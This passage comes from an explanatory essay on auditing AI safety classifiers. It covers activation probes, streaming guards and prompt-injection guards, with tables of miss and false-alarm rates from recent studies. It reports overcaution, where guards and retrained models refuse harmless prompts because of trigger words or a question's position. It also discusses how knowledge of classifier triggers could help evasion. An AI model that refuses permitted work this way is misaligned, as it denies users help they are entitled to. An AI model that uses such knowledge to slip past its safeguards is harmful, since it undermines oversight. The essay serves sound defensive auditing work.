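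They compared several ways of pooling. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in the average. MultiMax takes the highest token score from each of several heads and adds them up. The probe they selected for further work slides a window of ten tokens along the input, computes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. This builds on the "max of rolling means" in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

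| Classifier | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% | 36% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14% |

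The mean probe missed almost every harmful long input, and learned weights helped only a little. Taking maxima almost eliminated the misses but raised more false alarms, and a version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. False alarms probably accumulate over tokens as they do over chunks. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, 900,000 tokens would produce at least one such score 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single high score less likely to determine the result.

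Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well as the window but took 22 times as much compute. The rates also depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses.

The window helped much less with conversations. The selected probe still missed 26% of the harmful ones, in which the intent became clear only over several turns. A ten-token window may never contain enough of such a conversation to score highly, much as no single chunk contains the trigger in the both-triggers case.

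*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe designed to keep a few technical terms from determining whether an exchange is classified as harmful. The probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and a training penalty discourages uneven scores on harmless text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

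However, the eight windows can overlap. A window starts at every token, so all eight can contain the same one. If that token scores 100 and its neighbours score −1, each window averages 5.3, and the average across all eight is also 5.3. The researchers also report that their probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of specialist terms, and the laboratory report would fit that description.

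### Is the highest-scoring window the cause?

When a probe's final score comes only from its highest-scoring window, an investigator could read off that window's position without extra computation. But the position shows where the probe responded, and the text that caused the response may be elsewhere in the input.

One reason is that activations carry information from earlier text, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. In the case with both triggers, the highest-scoring window might therefore contain only passage 12, as with the refusal direction.

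A high local score may also mean very little. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) took a probe trained on the last token of each prompt, applied it at every position and kept the highest score. This method flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest for all three models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token. Investigators need to train a probe for the way they intend to use it.

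*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar conversion, which removes the averaging step from a classifier trained on whole texts and applies the rest to each token, giving every token a harmfulness score. The paper shows the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens as examples. Readers can judge from these whether the scores look sensible, but not whether removing those tokens would change the classification.

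Streaming guards score a response token by token as the model writes it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tested one on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The guard's first version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to score the prompt and largely ignore the response. It could flag the first words of a harmless answer because of something in the question.

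The guard learned this shortcut from its training data, where the harm began at the first token in 98% of the unsafe responses. The researchers corrected the problem with new examples in which about half of the unsafe responses became harmful partway through.

Other streaming guards also respond too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard tended to intervene before that point, which the paper attributes to keywords.

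Training labels that show where unsafe text begins can help a classifier locate that text, even if they barely change how many unsafe responses it detects. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a probe trained on such labels. Its median highest score was 0.002 before the unsafe text began and 0.984 afterward, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it responded a median of 5 tokens late. In a small trial, a probe trained without the labels detected about as many unsafe responses, but its median delay was 25 tokens.

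Even the labels for where harm begins are open to question. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that harm often depends on a combination of words and their context, so it may not begin at any particular token. These studies also located harm in responses, and a trigger in a long input may be harder to locate.

An investigator can test the highest-scoring window by replacing it with neutral text, as they would a fragment from delta debugging. If the classifier still flags the document, the next-highest window is worth testing. If the flag disappears, the investigator should restore the window and replace earlier passages one at a time. For example, if replacing passage 5 removes the high score in passage 12, the trigger includes both passages.

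## Can localization audit a safety classifier?

Localization explains one verdict at a time, while an audit tests whether a classifier reacts to the right things in general. Running the same localization tests on many inputs partly shows this. It works best for false alarms, because each one provides a flagged text to examine. It reveals much less about harmful inputs that the classifier missed.

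### What an audit has to establish

A classifier can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it flags threats only because they contain the word "kill", it will also flag a question about how to kill a computer process. An audit therefore has to check what the classifier's verdicts are based on, as well as whether they are correct.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
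| The verdict rests on the harmful content | Replace only the harmful passage with harmless text | The classifier still flags the document |
| Harmless words don't decide the verdict | Add or remove a suspect word in a harmless document | The verdict changes |
| The verdict survives changes to irrelevant text | Reword, move or replace unrelated passages | The verdict changes |
| The stated category fits the span | Compare the category with the passage whose removal ends the flag | They concern different subjects |

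The laboratory report contains nothing harmful, so the first test doesn't apply. In the single-trigger case, the classifier fails the second test because the harmless names in passage 5 determine the verdict. It passes the fourth test because the category is biology and passage 5 is about bacteria. A category can therefore match the span even when the verdict is wrong.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) separates three claims about a suspect cue, such as the length of an AI agent's record of actions. The weakest is that the cue alone predicts the labels in a test set. A stronger claim is that the guard's decisions vary with the cue. The strongest is that the guard's decision changes between paired inputs that differ only in the cue. If most of the unsafe documents in a test set mention bacteria, the word "bacteria" predicts the labels regardless of how the guard behaves,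 and only the paired test can show that the word affects the guard's decision.

### Trigger words, position and unrelated text

A prompt injection is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a model. It can arrive in a user's message or in a web page or file that the model reads. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defences against such attacks on harmless inputs. Five of the defences were guards that classify a prompt before the main model sees it. The researchers measured how often each guard flagged ordinary harmless prompts, and how often it flagged 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. They then removed those words and retested the prompts.

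| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The first two columns of figures come from different prompts, so the trigger words may not explain the whole difference. The last two columns are a fairer comparison. Lakera Guard's flag rate was 49 points higher on prompts with trigger words than on ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points, or about 12 prompts. Something else in those prompts must have caused most of the false alarms. ProtectAI v2's rate was 40 points higher on prompts with trigger words, and removing the words lowered it by 30. Deepset flagged almost everything with or without the words, so the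 test is little help in identifying what it reacts to.

Two other defences, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the main model. Li and colleagues write that a trigger word raised refusals by 40–50% in both kinds of defence, but their figures show increases that large for only two of the guards. The retrained models refused between 0% and 16% of the prompts with trigger words. Llama 3 already refused 7% of these prompts without a defence, and retraining raised that rate by 5 to 9 points.

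General safety guards react less to these words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several on NotInject, the apparent source of the 113 prompts. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word, 5.3% of those with two and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. An auditor who tested only one word at a time could therefore miss their combined effect.

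Whether a model refuses harmless text can depend more on the text's position than on its words. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often models refused each one. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 retrained with StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second. Mistral retrained with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. Without retraining, neither model refused more than 4% in either place. When they gave a retrained Mistral model five questions at once, it refused more often at each later position.

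These defences teach a model to disregard instructions in the material it is working on. The model may refuse a second question because it applies that lesson too widely. The experiment also covered only retrained models, so it doesn't show that separate guards have the same bias. Lek and colleagues tested guards by moving the decisive words of a prompt and adding filler. Several guards became much less accurate when those words came early in a longer prompt.

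They also tested whether guards judge the right text. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges only the response should give the same verdict both times. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The increase was zero for ShieldGemma and 0.4 points for NemoGuard, both of which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

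### From many attributions to a list of suspect words

All of these tests start with a cue that someone already suspects. When auditors don't know what to look for, they can collect attributions from many inputs and see which words keep scoring highly. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, did this with BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia:

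1. Compute a gradient score for every token in each toxic training comment.
2. Keep only the five highest-scoring words in each comment.
3. Average each word's score over all the toxic comments, counting zero where it wasn't in the top five.
4. Discard words that occur fewer than 20 times, and take the ten with the highest averages.

The words on such a list are only candidate causes, because a word may score highly by appearing next to the real cause. Ebert and colleagues therefore inserted each word at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic comments, and masked it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. They did the same with the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data, and with 13 identity terms that an earlier study had compiled. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity.

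| Word list | Inserted into non-toxic comments | Masked in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated salience | +41 points | −34 points |
| Association with the label | +31 points | −22 points |
| Identity terms | +6 points | −12 points |

The classifier was clearly sensitive to the words on the first list, but that isn't necessarily a fault. Inserting an insult can make a harmless comment toxic, in which case the score should rise, so someone still has to judge whether the altered text is harmless. A small average effect can also hide serious errors. The identity terms had little effect overall, yet the classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" an 85% probability of being toxic.

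Aggregated salience also misses some shortcuts. Ebert and colleagues note that it ignores word order, token position and text length. It would not have found the bias against second questions.

A newer method can test for patterns as well as single words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The program keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern and preserve the meaning, and the program measures

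average change = mean of [*p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)]

If this change is clearly negative, the classifier relies on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The odds of a contradiction there were 2.86 times as high when "never" appeared, but this alone doesn't show that a model uses the word. Of ten patterns, the final test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, so a list of suspect words for one classifier needs retesting on another.

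Removing confirmed shortcuts may not repair a classifier. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) identified 14 internal features that malicious-prompt classifiers used as shortcuts. Disabling all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. The same redundancy can hide a cue from an auditor who deletes one word at a time, as in the either-trigger case.

The paper also compared ordinary attributions with a version that gives less weight to features that don't carry over to other datasets. The reweighting changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The ordinary attributions therefore included many features specific to one dataset, which an auditor could mistake for general behavior of the classifier.

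### Classifiers that locate evidence themselves

Some guards can indicate which text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard is given each label in turn and estimates how probable the text would be:

*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

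A positive score means the label "unsafe" explains the text better. The program scores tokens by leave-one-out, masking each one in turn and measuring how far *s* falls.

Lek and colleagues tested the scores by rewriting unsafe prompts, rather than by comparing the scores with words that people had marked. The program masked the highest-scoring tokens, LLaDA-Guard filled the gaps with text that suited the label "safe", and Qwen3Guard classified the result. The table shows the share of prompts that became safe, averaged over the datasets, at the smallest and largest of five limits on how much of a prompt the program could change.

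| Source of the token scores | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, leave-one-out | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model. They suggest that leave-one-out finds influential tokens better than attention does, especially when the program can change only a little. The other rows don't show that LLaDA-Guard is easier to explain than other guards, since Lek and colleagues used leave-one-out only on LLaDA-Guard.

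The test also doesn't distinguish harmful content from a harmless trigger word. If LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard both wrongly flag text because of the same harmless word, replacing that word counts as a success. A rewrite can also change the request completely. In one example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe".

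The Qwen team (2025) trained a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token of a response as it appears. To create the training labels, the team cut each unsafe response off after every token and had several models complete it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial. Harmless text can also have unsafe completions, so another model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions, and every token after it, received the whole response's label of unsafe or controversial.

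The labels thus mark where a response becomes unsafe, and labels after that point add no information about location. To test the guard, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The first token that the guard flagged was in that sentence 86% of the time. In 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Qwen removed samples on which the annotators disagreed, so the rest were probably easier than average. A flag can also fall in the right sentence but before the first unsafe word, which would fit *NExT-Guard*'s finding that this guard tends to intervene early.

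Streaming labels don't help with the laboratory report, because the guard labels a user's prompt only once, at its final token. An investigator would still have to remove passages to find the trigger.

### Cited evidence and decisive evidence

A guard may also explain its verdict by quoting or describing part of the text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the verdicts of 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final responses. Only four of the models, from three families, gave explanations that the researchers could compare with reference evidence. They measured the overlap with

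token F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the guard's evidence + tokens in the reference evidence)

The four models scored between 9.5% and 14.9%. The best, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 of 88% for its verdicts on prompts but only 12% for its evidence.

The guards may have pointed to the right place despite their low scores. Suppose the reference is a ten-word quotation, and a guard's 100-word explanation includes all ten words. The token F1 is only 2 × 10/110, or 18%. The references also came mostly from three other language models, and people stepped in only when no model on the majority side had supplied an exact quotation. The annotating models had to quote evidence even for the 43% of prompts that were safe, but it isn't obvious which words show that an ordinary question is harmless.

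Wu and colleagues also checked whether guards named the right category for a prompt. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had an F1 of 62%, YuFeng-XGuard-8B 53%, NemotronGuard 27% and PolyGuard-8B 17%. Yet PolyGuard-8B had the best verdicts on prompts, with an F1 of 91%, so accurate verdicts don't imply accurate categories. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) similarly found that guards that judge images as well as text can correctly label something harmful but be wrong about whom it targets, what kind of harm it is or what attitude it expresses.

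The words a classifier quotes could match the reference evidence perfectly without having affected its verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which reaches a verdict without writing out its reasoning and lists the words that make a prompt unsafe. LR-Guard can later reconstruct a written explanation, which the paper evaluates by its similarity to its teacher model's reasoning. A close match shows that LR-Guard can imitate the teacher's explanations, but those explanations may not describe how LR-Guard reached its own verdict.

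An auditor can test whether the passage a safety classifier cites was decisive by replacing it with neutral text. If the classifier still flags the document, the citation may be misleading. The citation could still be correct if other passages also trigger the flag, so the auditor should test the cited passage alone before rejecting the citation.

An auditor also has to know which of a guard's outputs decided the verdict. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that separately predicts whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves and which of 11 attack strategies it uses. Under its full set of rules, any predicted harm or attack strategy makes the final verdict "unsafe", even if the safety prediction is "safe". In that case, gradients of the safety prediction would explain the overridden output rather than the verdict.

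### What verdicts, scores and weights allow

An auditor who sees only a classifier's verdicts can still test each document with and without a suspect word. Suppose the classifier gives consistent verdicts on 400 harmless documents, and inserting the word flips 12 of them (3%) from safe to unsafe. If the word had no effect and flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 1 in 2,048. Testing 100 words on these documents takes 40,400 requests, including the originals. That would cost about $1,300 at Fable 5.2's input price if each document were as long as the laboratory report. Searching a whole vocabulary this way would be far more expensive, so the auditor needs a good list of suspect words.

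An auditor who can see the classifier's scores can find words that raise the unsafe score without changing the verdict. If the threshold is 0.5, a word that raises one document's score from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the verdict, but it could cause a false alarm in a document that starts at 0.3. The auditor also needs fewer documents, because every document provides a measurement, not just the few whose verdict flips.

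People with the classifier's weights can use gradients to list the parts of the input that might trigger it, and can disable internal features to see whether the classifier relies on them. They still need paired tests to confirm what they find. Developers can also search the training data for words that predict the labels, and run the classifier separately from the main model.

Outsiders often can't tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. The API fields show when Anthropic's classifiers have declined a request, but a chat window may show only that the system wouldn't help. Even with those fields, an auditor can't see whether the model would have refused an input that a classifier blocked. If the model itself declines, a classifier that reads the output has nothing harmful to flag. An auditor who counts every refusal together could attribute the model's sensitivity to the classifier.

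### Missed harm and biased samples

Suppose a classifier receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 800 of these and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones (0.1%). An auditor who examines all 1,799 flagged requests could in principle find every false alarm and work out what triggered it. The 200 harmful requests it missed are among the 998,201 that passed, about one in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 passed requests would have an 18% chance of including any of them.

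Attribution can help explain a miss once someone has found it. Removing passages may show that harmless text weakened the classifier's response to a harmful passage, and gradients can reveal words that lower the unsafe score. In the Wikipedia data, Ebert and colleagues found a group of automatically generated comments that began with "redirect talk:", which the classifier apparently treated as strong evidence that a comment was not toxic. But finding misses requires inputs that people already know to be harmful, such as a labelled test set. Auditors who rely on flagged traffic could find every verdict they examined justified even if the classifier missed most of the harmful inputs.

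Flagged traffic isn't a fair sample of false alarms, because users who complain about refusals may differ from those who rephrase the request or give up. If most complaints come from hospital laboratories, words such as "culture" and "strain" will be common in the refused documents whether or not they caused the refusals. The auditor should compare harmless documents from the same laboratories with and without each word, including documents that the classifier passed. The 113 test prompts with trigger words were written to provoke mistakes, so a 59% false-alarm rate on them doesn't predict the rate on ordinary requests.

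### The case for outside audits

Knowing what triggers a classifier can also help people evade it. This is a reason to be careful with audit results, but a weak reason to leave auditing entirely to developers. Developers decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block, and usually only they can measure how many they block. For example, the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported came from its own tests. People whose requests were refused can't check such figures or learn which words to avoid.

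The risk also depends on what the auditor publishes. A finding that a guard flags harmless prompts containing certain words mainly helps users and developers. A ranked list of the words behind a classifier's correct detections would be much more useful to someone trying to avoid detection. Li and colleagues tested only harmless prompts and reported overall rates without details that could assist an attack. Outside auditors could likewise publish their methods and error rates but give the word lists to the developer, who can then retrain the classifier and let the auditors repeat the tests.
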